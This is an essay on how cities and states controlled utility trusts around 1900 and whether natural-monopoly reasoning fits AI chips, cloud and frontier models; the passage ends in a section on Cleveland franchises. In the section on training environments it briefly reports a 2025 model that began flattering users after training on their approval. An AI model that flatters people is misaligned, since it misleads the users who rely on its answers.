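# Lessons from early twentieth-century utility trusts for controlling concentrated AI infrastructure

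## Streetcar and electric monopolies, and concentration in AI

A utility trust was a company, or a group of companies under common control, that provided most or all of a city's streetcar, electric or gas service. These trusts spread through American cities between about 1890 and 1910, and many ran both the streetcars and the electric lights. Some cities and states responded to them with contracts that fixed fares in return for the use of the streets, and some set up state boards to fix rates. Others bought the company, built a public competitor, or left it alone.

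The episode matters again because artificial intelligence now depends on expensive infrastructure with few owners. Five companies own most of the compute, meaning the chips and data centers used to train and run AI models, and about as many developers use it to build frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, notes that observers often compare the AI building boom to railroads, electricity and telecoms, usually to argue about whether a crash is coming. It is a separate question whether the methods that cities and states used on a streetcar company would work on a cloud company or an AI developer. Anyone who thinks they would has to defend the comparison point by point, and it is weak on some points.

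### How the trusts formed

In the 1880s a large American city typically had several streetcar companies, each with its own lines and horses. It also had several lighting companies, whose small generating stations served only the blocks around them. Electric motors changed the streetcar business first. Frank Sprague's electric line opened in Richmond, Virginia, in 1888, and by the early 1900s nearly all street railways ran on electricity. Converting required new cars, heavier track, overhead wire and a power station. Companies that could not raise the money sold out to better-financed companies.

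Price wars pushed the same way. The economic historian Troesken (2006), in *Regime Change and Corruption*, gives the case of gas in Chicago, where rival companies on the west side drove the price down from $2.25 per thousand cubic feet to $1.00 in the late 1880s. Within a few years all the city's competing gas companies had merged into one, and rates went up by 25 percent. Troesken finds the same sequence of price war, merger and price increase in Atlanta, Baltimore, Buffalo, Cleveland and New York. Two companies with pipes under the same street can hardly take them up again, so each has reason to keep selling at almost any price above its running costs until one buys the other. (If the Chicago increase started from $1.00, customers still paid far less after the merger than before the price war, which complicates the usual story of monopoly.)

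In Milwaukee, for example, a group led by the financier Henry Villard bought the city's separate streetcar lines and its electric lighting companies in the early 1890s and combined them. The depression that began in 1893 bankrupted the venture, and in 1896 its backers reorganized it as The Milwaukee Electric Railway and Light Company. The North American Company, a holding company Villard had founded in 1890, controlled the business.

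### Why one company ran both

Part of the reason was technical. Early streetcars and lamps ran on different kinds of current at different voltages, so a station built for one was of little use to the other. In the 1890s engineers adopted equipment that could convert current from a single large station into the form each customer needed, which allowed one set of generators to power streetcars and light homes.

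That was worth doing because the customers wanted power at different hours. A generating plant has to be big enough for its busiest moment, and nobody could store electricity cheaply in bulk. A company that sold only lighting therefore owned engines that stood nearly idle until dusk. Take an imaginary city with three loads, measured in megawatts:

| Time of day | Streetcars | Lighting | Factories | All three |
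|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning rush, 6–9 | 10 | 2 | 7 | 19 |
| Working day, 9–5 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 16 |
| Evening rush, 5–7 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Evening, 7–11 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 15 |
| Night, 11–6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Highest load | 10 | 10 | 10 | 19 |

Three separate companies would each need a 10-megawatt plant, for a total of 30 megawatts. A single company serving all their customers would need only 19 megawatts, because the three peaks never coincide. Average demand over the day is about 12.9 megawatts, so the separate plants would run at 43 percent of capacity and the combined plant at 68 percent. If a megawatt of plant costs $100,000, and interest and wear cost a tenth of that each year, the separate companies would pay $300,000 a year in plant costs and the combined company $190,000 to supply the same electricity.

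The capacity saved by combining loads depends heavily on the season. On a dark December afternoon, people turn on their lamps while the factories are still working and the streetcars are full. If lighting rises to 10 megawatts and factories to 7 during the evening rush, with streetcars at 9, the combined load is 26 megawatts. A plant built for that day saves 4 megawatts rather than 11. Mixed loads gave large companies a real advantage, but how much varied with the latitude and the length of the factory shift, and promoters selling shares had a strong incentive to quote the summer figure.

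Street rights were the other reason to combine streetcar and lighting companies. A streetcar company already had the city's permission to set poles and string wire along the main roads, and lighting lines could hang from the same poles. A combined company also bargained with one set of politicians over both services.

None of this strictly required common ownership. In Chicago, Samuel Insull's Commonwealth Edison got its mixture of loads by contract, selling current to streetcar companies it did not own. But with a contract, one side might reopen the bargain after the other had built a power station to fulfill it. Common ownership removed that danger but put two essential services under the control of one owner.

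AI has something similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, sorts how Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta use their chips into renting capacity to customers, running their own AI laboratories, and powering products such as search and advertising. An owner with all these uses can, in principle, run experiments when customers send fewer queries. Epoch does not make the comparison with power stations. One reason to discount it for now is that the leaders of most major AI companies say they want more chips than they can get, and mixed loads save little when chips are rarely idle.

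### Sunk money and who can seize it

Track, cable and power stations are sunk investments, assets that nobody can move or resell for much, so their owners lose bargaining power once they have built them. Suppose a company spends $1 million on track, takes in $200,000 a year in fares, and pays $120,000 a year for wages, power and repairs. The remaining $80,000 is its quasi-rent, the income above running costs that repays the investment. Before laying the track, the company can refuse a bad deal. Afterwards, a city council could cut fares until revenue barely covered the $120,000, and the company would still run the cars, because pulling up the rails would recover almost nothing.

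So the company first wanted a promise in the form of a franchise, a contract in which a city let a company use its streets in return for terms on price, service and duration. Gas and electric franchises typically ran for twenty to fifty years, according to Troesken, with a ceiling on price and a minimum standard of service. A franchise protected the investor only as far as politicians honored it, and a councilman could seek a bribe from the same $80,000 that the council could take for the riders.

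Troesken defines corruption as the "illicit sale of political influence" and includes such extortion in it. He also includes patronage, in which politicians buy votes with well-paid jobs, and regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Charging a company for an exclusive franchise is not corrupt under this definition, as long as the public gets the money.

A holding company's business is owning controlling shares in other companies. Through one such company, the North American Company, a small group of investors could direct the utilities of Milwaukee and other cities, even though the company laid no track itself.

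Unlike the owner of streetcar track, the owner of chips can ship them to another site or sell them, though they lose value quickly. Kshirsagar gives chips a useful life of one to three years, compared with forty to fifty for the generating plants of the 1920s and 1930s. The estimate for chips looks low. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it at 3.9 years, and chips remain in wide use for other work after that. On either figure, the owner must earn the money back within a few years. A government that wanted to put pressure on the owner of a power station had decades to do it, but with chips it would have to act quickly or target longer-lived parts of the business, such as the buildings and the power supply.

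### Control from 1850 to 1935

The dates below follow Troesken's account of gas and electric companies, except for the last two, which come from Kshirsagar.

| Date | Form of control | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 1850–1899 | Franchise | Cities controlled companies by long contracts |
| 1887 | State commission | Massachusetts created a statewide body to regulate utilities |
| 1900–1909 | Municipal regulation | Ten states, including California and Ohio, let their cities set rates directly |
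| 1907–1909 | State commission | Georgia, New York, Wisconsin, Vermont and Michigan followed Massachusetts |
| 1910–1920 | State commission | Twenty-nine more states created commissions |
| 1932 | Collapse | Insull's group of utilities failed, with investor losses above $2 billion |
| 1935 | Federal law | Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act to break up utility combinations |

Municipal regulation gave cities more power over utility prices than franchises had. A franchise required the company's consent, and a city had no general power to set prices without it. In a 1904 case about Chicago gas, a federal court said this power belonged to the state unless the legislature had given it to the city. The new laws gave cities that power, so once a franchise expired, the council could set a rate without the company's agreement. States then transferred the power from cities to commissions,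 which were state bodies that set utility prices and service rules.

Public ownership grew unevenly alongside the rest of the sequence, so it has no single place in it. It went furthest in water supply, where cities owned 43 percent of the companies in 1890 and 68 percent in 1920.

Troesken concludes from this history that corruption occurred under every regime, and that changing the regime changed the form of corruption without ending it. Under each regime, corruption grew worse until voters would no longer tolerate it. If that is right, a reformer who chooses one of these instruments is also choosing which kind of corruption to fight, and should expect to have to change instruments again.

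### Who holds what in AI

The AI supply chain has four layers. Chips go into data centers, and cloud companies rent out much of the capacity. Developers use that capacity to train and run frontier models. Applications, such as chatbots and coding tools, are built on those models. The layers differ in how concentrated they are and in which companies control them.

Chips have the narrowest bottlenecks in AI infrastructure. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's designs made up over 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025 and about half of the chips sold. Google was second, with chips it uses mainly in its own data centers. Neither company manufactures its own chips. One firm, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes nearly all leading AI chips. Three firms make most of the specialized memory that goes into them, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the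 machines that print their finest features. The balance among designers may be shifting. Broadcom doubled its shipments of Google's chips, measured by computing power, between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Ownership of the installed chips is also concentrated, though no single company has a majority. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Google was the largest holder. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share at around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, with about three quarters of that on chips Google designed. The compute outside these five companies belongs to smaller cloud firms such as CoreWeave, Chinese companies, AI developers that buy their own chips, research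 laboratories, and government-sponsored projects that companies mostly own.

AI data centers are more dispersed than their ownership. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports from Epoch's data that more than 60 very large AI data centers were running or under construction in July 2026, and that they accounted for roughly 27 percent of deployed compute. Only three of the top 60 were in China. Customs records show a similar pattern, with about 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

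Cloud market figures are broader, since they cover what companies spend on renting any kind of computing. Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* gives Amazon 28 percent of that spending in the last quarter of 2025, Microsoft 21 percent and Google 14 percent, for a combined 63 percent. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, also using Synergy's data, puts their combined share at 67 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The two reports may define the market differently, so the higher figure is not good evidence that their share grew. Haranas (2026) reports in *Cloud Market Share Q3* that the market had reached $168 billion by the third quarter. Google had gained three percentage points in a year, and Amazon had lost three. Anthropic and SpaceX, which both develop AI models, joined the ten largest cloud providers for the first time.

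For frontier models, the best available measure of size is how much compute each developer uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents, a unit that converts every chip into the number of Nvidia H100s that would match its peak speed:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
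| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The ranges overlap, so the order of the top two is uncertain and may well have changed since. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The five developers' medians add up to 6.1 million. Epoch AI estimates that the compute in operation worldwide at the end of 2025 was between 12 and 16 million, which would give the five developers 38 to 51 percent of it. Much of the world's AI hardware is therefore used for something other than building and serving frontier models.

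Concentration in AI applications can't be measured with a single percentage, because chatbots, coding tools, search and office software are different markets. OpenAI's products have around one billion users. Microsoft and Google sell AI models to software companies and compete with those companies through their own office programs.

By these numbers, concentration in AI is looser than it was in Milwaukee in 1900. Milwaukee riders had no rival streetcar company to switch to, whereas businesses can choose among AI developers, and the developers have some choice of whom to rent computing from. Kshirsagar describes OpenAI as tied to Microsoft's data centers and the leading independent developers as "subordinate partners" of the cloud companies. OpenAI and Anthropic do depend on other companies, since they own very little of the hardware they use, but the dependence is less exclusive than Kshirsagar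 suggests. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI rents from Oracle and CoreWeave as well as Microsoft, and that Anthropic rents from both Amazon and Google. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, a direct competitor.

TSMC and ASML most closely resemble a utility monopoly, though both are outside the United States and far upstream of end customers. Google is probably the closest equivalent to the combined streetcar and lighting company, because it designs chips, owns more compute than anyone else, develops a frontier model and sells the applications that use it. Both comparisons are inferences from market shares, which alone do not establish a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve at lower total cost than two or more.

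### What control was for

Reformers wanted cheaper fares and gas, reliable service, and an end to bribery in the city council. But Novak (2023) argues in *American Antimonopoly and the Rise of Regulated Industries Law* that American hostility to monopoly in this period was above all about who held power in a self-governing republic. Senator John Sherman, introducing the antitrust act of 1890 that bears his name, warned against submitting to an "autocrat of trade", whom he compared to kings and emperors. The economist Henry Carter Adams, who worked for the federal railroad commission, thought that some monopolies were unavoidable and that the real choice was between an irresponsible monopoly and one established by law and run for the public. Utility law grew out of Adams's position. It tolerated monopolies but attached duties to them, including duties to serve everyone and not to discriminate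 between customers.

The worry about private power applies readily to AI, but the worry about price applies less well because computing keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's H100 of 2022 cost six times as much as its leading chip of 2016 but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Falling prices can still hide large profits, and Kshirsagar thinks the trouble will show up in how AI companies treat their customers. An electric company sold power at a regulated rate, could not tell which factories used it most cleverly, and was in no position to become a manufacturer. A company that sells access to an AI model can see what its customers build, charge them more as they grow, and release a rival product. Kshirsagar allows that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could weaken that power over customers. The complaint is still about price and fair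 dealing, and the reformers of 1907 would have recognized it.

Safety and national security would have been less familiar reasons to control a utility in the early twentieth century. Live wires and leaking gas could kill people, and governments made rules about both, but those accidents hurt people nearby, and inspectors knew what a sound wire looked like. Nobody has an equally settled test for whether a frontier model might help someone build a weapon or act against its operators' instructions. Price regulation would not supply one, because a commission sets rates from a company's costs and an allowed return on its investment, whether or not the model is safe. Lower prices might even increase the danger, since a cheap model that its owner must sell to everyone spreads further than an expensive one. Competition can also add risk. A second gas company in Chicago made gas cheaper, and a second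 frontier developer likewise makes AI cheaper, but it is also one more organization whose mistakes and stolen files could do harm.

Governments have already begun to control compute for these reasons, mostly with tools that don't come from utility law. Several governments impose special requirements on models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023 and again in April 2025, then partly loosened them later that year. An export control is close to the reverse of a duty to serve, because it requires sellers to refuse certain customers. It is also hard to enforce on goods as small as chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or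 about a third of all the compute in the country.

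## Whether electricity and AI are natural monopolies

Utility law allowed monopolies largely because its supporters thought competition in gas, electricity and street railways wasted money. Two companies would dig up the same street to lay two sets of pipes, and customers would pay for both. If the same reasoning applies to AI, a government has grounds to accept a single supplier and regulate its prices. Otherwise, that policy would protect a company from equally capable rivals.

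### The cost test

Economists test for a natural monopoly by looking for cost subadditivity. Write C(q) for the lowest cost at which one company can produce a quantity q. An industry is a natural monopoly at a given total output if

C(q₁ + q₂) < C(q₁) + C(q₂)

for every way of dividing that output between two companies, and likewise among three or more. The test concerns costs and ignores market shares, so a market with one seller can fail it and a market with five can pass.

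Take a gas company that pays F = $600,000 a year for its works and mains, however much it sells, and c = $0.50 in coal and labor for each thousand cubic feet. Its cost is C(q) = F + cq. If the city uses a million of these units a year, one company spends $1.1 million, or $1.10 a unit. Two companies spend $1.7 million between them, or $1.70 a unit. It makes no difference how they divide the customers, because

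C(q₁) + C(q₂) − C(q₁ + q₂) = (F + cq₁) + (F + cq₂) − (F + c(q₁ + q₂)) = F.

The second company always adds one more F, the cost of a second set of works and mains.

By this formula, any business with a fixed cost and a steady unit cost is a natural monopoly, so meeting the definition is a poor guide to policy. The size of F relative to the other costs matters more. If the city grows until it uses 100 million units, one company spends $50.6 million and two spend $51.2 million. The industry is still a natural monopoly, but the extra cost of having a second company has fallen from 55 percent of the single company's costs to 1.2 percent, and customers might gladly pay that for a choice of supplier.

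The formula also holds only if one plant can meet all demand. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give the example of a factory that can make every ping-pong ball the world wants. A second factory would be a waste. But if demand outgrows the first factory, another company may be able to build the next one more cheaply than the original owner, and the argument for a single owner no longer holds.

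### Electricity and gas

Electricity supply became more of a natural monopoly as its technology changed. A direct-current station could reach only nearby customers, because copper wire was expensive and the voltage dropped quickly with distance. Alternating current removed that limit around 1900. Transformers raised the voltage for transmission and lowered it again for the customer, so one large station outside town could replace many small ones.

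*Capture or contract?* (Lyon and Wilson, 2012) plots generating costs by plant size, using the 1917 federal census of electric companies. Larger plants had lower costs per kilowatt-hour, and only plants producing at least 200,000 megawatt-hours a year, the largest size on the chart, reached the lowest cost. Lyon and Wilson describe that output as enough for a third of the average state's population.

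That last comparison mixes two units. Lyon and Wilson divide 200,000 megawatt-hours by the 281 kilowatt-hours that an average customer used in a year, which gives about 712,000 customers, and they set this against an average state population of 2.18 million people. But a customer was an account, often a whole household or a business. If each account stood for four people, one efficient plant could have supplied 2.8 million, more than the average state contained. The argument for monopoly in generation was therefore stronger in 1917 than their fraction suggests. (The curve may flatter the big plants, all the same. They were probably newer and busier than the small ones, so some of the saving may have had little to do with size.)

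The census curve covers generation but not the wires. A second line of poles down the same street costs nearly as much as the first and brings the customer nothing new. Generation lost its claim to be a natural monopoly later in the century, and Goldstein and Salib list power plants among the businesses that look like natural monopolies but turn out not to be. In *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*, McNish (2026) concludes from the deregulation of the 1970s to the 1990s that regulators should judge particular assets or services rather than whole companies, because attempts to introduce competition always failed for some assets but not for others.

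The gas price war on Chicago's west side in the late 1880s ended in a merger and a 25 percent increase in rates, as one would expect if competition between gas networks destroys itself. The citywide prices for every year from 1878 to 1924, which Troesken (1994) collected in *The Institutional Antecedents of State Utility Regulation*, fit that theory less neatly.

| Year | Price per thousand cubic feet | Events |
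|---|---|---|
| 1881 | $2.38 | Two new companies form |
| 1883 | $1.50 | Price war |
| 1884–1886 | $1.25 | Four more companies form by 1885 |
| 1887 | $1.38 | The companies organize the Chicago Gas Trust |
| 1888–1892 | $1.25 | Two more companies enter |
| 1897 | $1.00 | Illinois passes the Gas Acts |
| 1898–1905 | $1.00 | The companies merge into one, with no direct rate regulation |
| 1906 | $0.85 | The city now has power over rates |

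The new companies entered because gas had become cheaper to make. The older method baked coal in fireclay boxes for up to sixty hours. The newer "water gas" process passed steam and vaporized oil through burning coal. It needed a smaller plant and about a third of the space for fuel, which lowered F in the formula. The price war that followed put one entrant into receivership and cut the market value of the established Chicago Gas Light and Coke Company by about a third, as one would expect of companies with high sunk costs and low running costs.

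The merger did less than its organizers hoped. The citywide price rose by 10 percent in 1887 but was back at $1.25 a year later. The 25 percent rise on the west side may have been a return from a local price-war rate of $1.00 to the general rate of $1.25. From 1878 to 1897, a new company entered the market about once every two years. The Gas Acts, for which the gas companies had lobbied, then restricted entry and removed legal obstacles to merger, and Troesken records no new entrant through 1924. Chicago's lasting gas monopoly was thus partly a result of legislation, and we can't tell from the price record whether costs alone would have produced it.

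### The argument that machine learning is a natural monopoly

*Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (Narechania, 2022) argues that some machine-learning applications may be natural monopolies, particularly those with very high development and computing costs and strong network effects. The argument about costs works like the gas example. Training a model has a fixed cost F, and answering each query costs c. The average cost therefore falls as queries accumulate, which is why Narechania writes that the applications "seem computationally subadditive".

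A product has network effects when additional users make it more valuable to everyone. Narechania expected them to come from data. The first application on the market improves by learning from its customers' queries, and its better answers attract more customers, whose queries improve it further. A rival with an equally good design starts behind and may never catch up. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, applied this argument to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that chatbots and other applications are built on. In some fields, perhaps many, they expected only one or a few foundation models to emerge for each class of application. Brookings' *Market concentration implications of foundation models* adds economies of scope, which means that one company can produce several models for different uses more cheaply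 than several companies can.

Rising costs could have the same effect even without any advantage from data. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* puts the growth in computing used for frontier models at 4.1 times a year over fifteen years. Suppose AI customers pay $20 billion a year more than it costs to answer their queries, and each developer must spend $4 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can support five developers. If the cost of staying at the frontier then triples while the market doubles, it can support only three. Korinek and Vipra describe this race between costs and demand in *Concentrating Intelligence* and see in it "a growing force towards natural monopoly", partly offset by the growth of the market.

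Korinek and Vipra also describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a laboratory with a better model can use it to build the next one faster, so a small lead might grow until nobody else could compete. Gas and electricity have no good parallel, because owning a power station did little to help a company design a better one.

### The reply: fast followers and training environments

Goldstein and Salib accept that training a model is expensive and answering a query is cheap, but they argue that the cost of training is too small relative to the market to exclude competitors. They cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, and compare this with perhaps $5 billion a year for answering queries and the more than $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected in 2025.

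Goldstein and Salib are probably right about exclusion, but their figures still pass the formal test for natural monopoly. One developer with those costs would spend $6 billion, while two sharing the same customers would spend $7 billion, or 17 percent more. If fixed costs also include $4 billion of research before the training run, one developer spends $10 billion and two spend $15 billion. Goldstein and Salib have shown that several developers can cover their costs, but this doesn't show that one developer couldn't do the same work for less.

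Goldstein and Salib's point about followers weakens the monopoly argument more. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million in two years. GPT-4 cost OpenAI over $100 million, and in late 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its stronger V3 model for just over $5 million. Critics pointed out that DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research, but Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure does too. They ask what would have happened to the railroad monopolies if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months. A second line would soon have cost so little that the waste of duplicating the first would hardly have mattered.

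Followers also gain from diminishing returns to computing. If a model's error rate is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, for example, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power gets an error rate only 12 percent higher. Customers may accept that difference in a customer-service chatbot, but it can ruin a task of several hundred steps, where one mistake may spoil every later step.

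Goldstein and Salib think changes in the technology have made Narechania's argument about data out of date. Since late 2024, developers have made much of their progress through reinforcement learning. They give a model hard problems whose answers a computer can check, let it make many attempts, and adjust it to favor the reasoning behind the successful ones. Developers therefore compete to build good training environments, which are collections of problems and simulated workplaces with a way to score the results. Chat records from ordinary users contribute little, and too much training on users' approval can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its models began to flatter people. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) likewise argues that competition authorities have overstated the danger of monopoly through control of data.

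This removes much of the snowball effect but leaves a large fixed cost. Engineers have to build the environments before anyone can train on them, and a developer can reuse a good one for every later model. Customers' data may also matter again. Goldstein and Salib imagine a model that learns an electrician's job by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands, and they concede they cannot rule out a future shortage of such data.

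Another argument favors leaving some market power alone. It draws on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the Nobel Prize in 2025, and holds that companies innovate most when they face competition but rivals cannot copy their work immediately. If a model costs $1 billion to develop and competitors match it after six months, the developer has to earn $1 billion above its running costs in that time. On this view, the developer would not build the model without some power over price, so regulators who forced the price down to running cost would save customers money on today's model but delay the next one. The argument supports only temporary profits. It weakens if competitors stop catching up, and it does not justify the market power of a company without competitors.

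### The test in late 2026

The market has not converged on one developer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest public models, and Meta and SpaceX also train models on an enormous scale. The best open-weight models come from China and trail by some months. The lead has changed repeatedly. In 2017 Google had the money, the computing power and the key research paper, but two much younger companies still overtook it. So far the evidence favors Goldstein and Salib over a prediction of a single winner. It better fits the "natural oligopoly" of a few firms that Narechania discusses as an alternative in the interview *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*.

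Falling prices are only limited evidence of competition, because a monopolist with falling costs may also lower its price to sell more. OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input to its o3 model, and $1.25 for its more capable successor, GPT-5. Goldstein and Salib treat this as a sign of competition. But Chicago's gas trust also cut its price while the cost of gas was falling, and the Encyclopedia of Chicago describes low rates as part of Samuel Insull's strategy for consolidating the region's utilities.

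*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts that AI models will follow the same path as early utilities and railroads, with prices falling to commodity levels and profits going to the businesses that use the models. Customers might benefit for a while, but in Chicago, prices near running costs drove the gas companies to combine. If several AI developers have to repay large training costs while charging prices close to running costs, some of them will have the same reason to merge or leave the market.

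The intelligence feedback loop is harder to judge from outside. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, which also have stronger models than any they have released. The gap between public models could therefore understate any one laboratory's lead. But several laboratories are running the loop at once, and none has visibly pulled ahead.

### Chips, cloud and models

McNish would treat an asset as a natural monopoly only if it met five conditions. Its economies of scale or network effects must continue as it grows. Rival versions must differ little. Its owner must be able to separate it from the competitive parts of the business. It must have looked like a monopoly for some time. Regulating it must serve an important public purpose. McNish developed these conditions for internet platforms, but they also help distinguish the layers of AI.

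The machines that print the finest features on chips come closest to being a natural monopoly. Only ASML makes them, and it sells them for up to $200 million each to a small number of chip factories. Because development costs are spread over so few machines, adding a second supplier would greatly increase the cost of each one. This is an inference from the market's structure, and a proper test would require data on ASML's costs.

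Whether chip manufacturing is a natural monopoly is less clear. TSMC has nearly all of the leading-edge AI business, but Narechania and Sitaraman noted in 2024 that Samsung could make chips with similarly small features. Each chip factory has limited capacity, so TSMC must build new factories to grow, just as a competitor would. Its advantage over that competitor must therefore come mostly from skill and experience. In chip design, 2023 estimates gave Nvidia between 80 and 95 percent of the market for AI graphics chips. Its share of all AI chips sold had fallen to about half by the end of 2025. The two figures count different things, but Google's success with its own chips suggests that no single designer has a decisive cost advantage.

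Cloud computing has the strongest campaign for utility status. In *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025) point out that computing, like electricity, is a uniform service that a company can measure and sell by the unit. They also cite high barriers to entry, such as the cost of a large data center, which can reach hundreds of millions of dollars. But customers spent $168 billion on cloud services in the third quarter of 2026. A market that large can fill many efficient data centers, and the cost of building one doesn't require the same company to own the others.

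Cloud customers stay with their provider because leaving is difficult. Narechania and Sitaraman describe companies that would have to rewrite software, hire people with different skills and pay "egress fees" to take their data out. Some businesses have said they would not switch even for a 20 percent discount. These obstacles give a supplier power over its existing customers without making it any cheaper than its rivals. Similar obstacles for streetcar riders would have given a city reason to regulate the company's conduct, but not to forbid a second line.

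Frontier models have large fixed costs, but they don't meet McNish's condition that rival versions differ little. One model may be better at mathematics and another at writing code, and a business may pay for both. These differences also weaken the simple cost formula, which treats q₁ and q₂ as amounts of the same good. The leading model has also changed rapidly, which is evidence against a lasting monopoly.

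Open-weight models strengthen this conclusion for models but weaken it for chips and cloud computing. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compete with its developer, but still needs chips to run it and often a cloud company to supply them. Narechania and Sitaraman add that some licenses restrict the largest rivals. The Llama 3.1 license, for example, required Meta's permission for applications with more than 700 million users. Goldstein and Salib's argument is narrower than their title suggests, because it leaves out chips and cloud computing, which they agree look more concentrated.

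### Track, mains and chips

AI chips need replacing far sooner than railroad track or gas mains, so they protect an incumbent from competition for less time. Kshirsagar notes that railroad track from the 1880s was still economically useful in the 1920s. A gas company with long-lived mains could threaten entrants for decades, because it had already paid for its pipes and could cut its price to running costs, while a newcomer still had to buy its own. The owner of AI chips can make that threat for only a few years before it has to buy new chips, much as an entrant would.

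Kshirsagar is more pessimistic about the short lives of AI chips. After the railroad and telecom busts, other companies could take over track and cable that had decades of use left. After an AI bust, a two-year-old chip would be worth little, so the only survivors might be companies such as Microsoft and Google that have enough cash to keep replacing their hardware. Short-lived chips therefore help entrants who can raise money but hurt those hoping to buy used hardware at a discount. So far, investors have been willing to fund entrants. Goldstein and Salib cite funding rounds in February 2026 of $110 billion for OpenAI and $30 billion for Anthropic. But Amazon and Nvidia were among OpenAI's investors, so some of the money for competition among models came from the more concentrated cloud and chip industries.

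The two industries differ just as much in how tied they are to one place. Streetcar track in Milwaukee could carry passengers only in Milwaukee, so the number of riders there limited how many companies could recover the cost of laying it. An AI developer can spread its training costs over customers in many countries, and a query from Milwaukee can go to a data center in Texas or Finland. This larger market can support more developers. Any one city or state also has less control, since a company can move its computing elsewhere and keep selling to customers in the place it left unless the law forbids it.

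### Which remedies need a natural monopoly

A finding of natural monopoly matters much more when a government wants to replace competition than when it wants to stop a particular abuse.

| Remedy | Does it depend on the finding? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| One protected supplier with regulated prices | Yes | Without a cost advantage, protection only keeps out useful rivals |
| Public ownership of the only supplier | Yes, if the aim is to avoid duplication | Several suppliers might do as well or better |
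| Forcing an owner to share an asset with rivals | Disputed | McNish says yes; Narechania and Sitaraman would act against oligopolies too |
| A public competitor | It works better without one | A second supplier repeats the fixed cost |
| Antitrust | No | Courts look for anticompetitive conduct |
| Structural separation | No | The concern is an owner who favors its own connected business |
| Safety rules | No | A model can do harm however many rivals it has |

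Specialists disagree about forced sharing because it takes something from a successful company. McNish asks why the law should make Google share its index of the web when nobody would make Tesla share the chassis of its cars. McNish answers that rivals can build a different and perhaps better chassis, whereas a second index mostly repeats the first at great expense. In September 2025 a federal court ordered Google to share some of its index data with competitors. By McNish's reasoning, a government would need similar evidence before it made an AI developer hand over a model, and the existence of several good models suggests that it would not find it. Narechania and Sitaraman would require less evidence. They consider a few entrenched firms reason enough for rules, and they want those rules in place before companies become too powerful to regulate.

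American antitrust law does not punish a company for having a monopoly it gained through a better product or good luck, so a natural monopolist could legally charge high prices for years. Utility regulation filled that gap for gas and electricity. Goldstein and Salib think utility regulation of frontier models would do more harm than good, even if one company could eventually serve everyone at the lowest cost. A regulator would have to decide what counts as adequate quality, and leading researchers disagree about which line of work will produce the next advance. Goldstein and Salib would rather let several companies try different approaches and accept that most of the money will be wasted. They still favor regulating AI's dangers, including its possible use in biological weapons.

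## Franchises: control by contract with the city

Before 1900, a city that accepted a single streetcar or gas company controlled it mainly through the franchise, a contract between the two. The city usually couldn't set a price without the company's agreement. A mayor who wanted lower fares could wait for the old contract to expire, offer a new one, or invite another company in. Tom Johnson, the mayor of Cleveland from 1901 to 1909, tried all three. He lost, but the contract that ended the dispute was among the most carefully designed of the period.

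### The terms

Duration, typically twenty to fifty years, mattered most because it determined how long the city and the company were bound by the price ceiling and the other terms. For a streetcar company, the service standard required particular routes and enough cars to run them. A company might pay the city a lump sum or a share of its receipts, and streetcar companies often had to pave the street between their rails. Some cities kept an option to buy the business at a price set by the contract or by arbitrators.

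An ordinance that Johnson's allies introduced in Cleveland illustrates what reformers wanted. *Tom L. Johnson and Cleveland Traction Wars, 1901–1909* (Lough, 2016) lists its terms for new streetcar lines: a fare of no more than three cents with transfers to every line, a maximum term of twenty years, modern equipment, and the city's right to buy the lines at any time.

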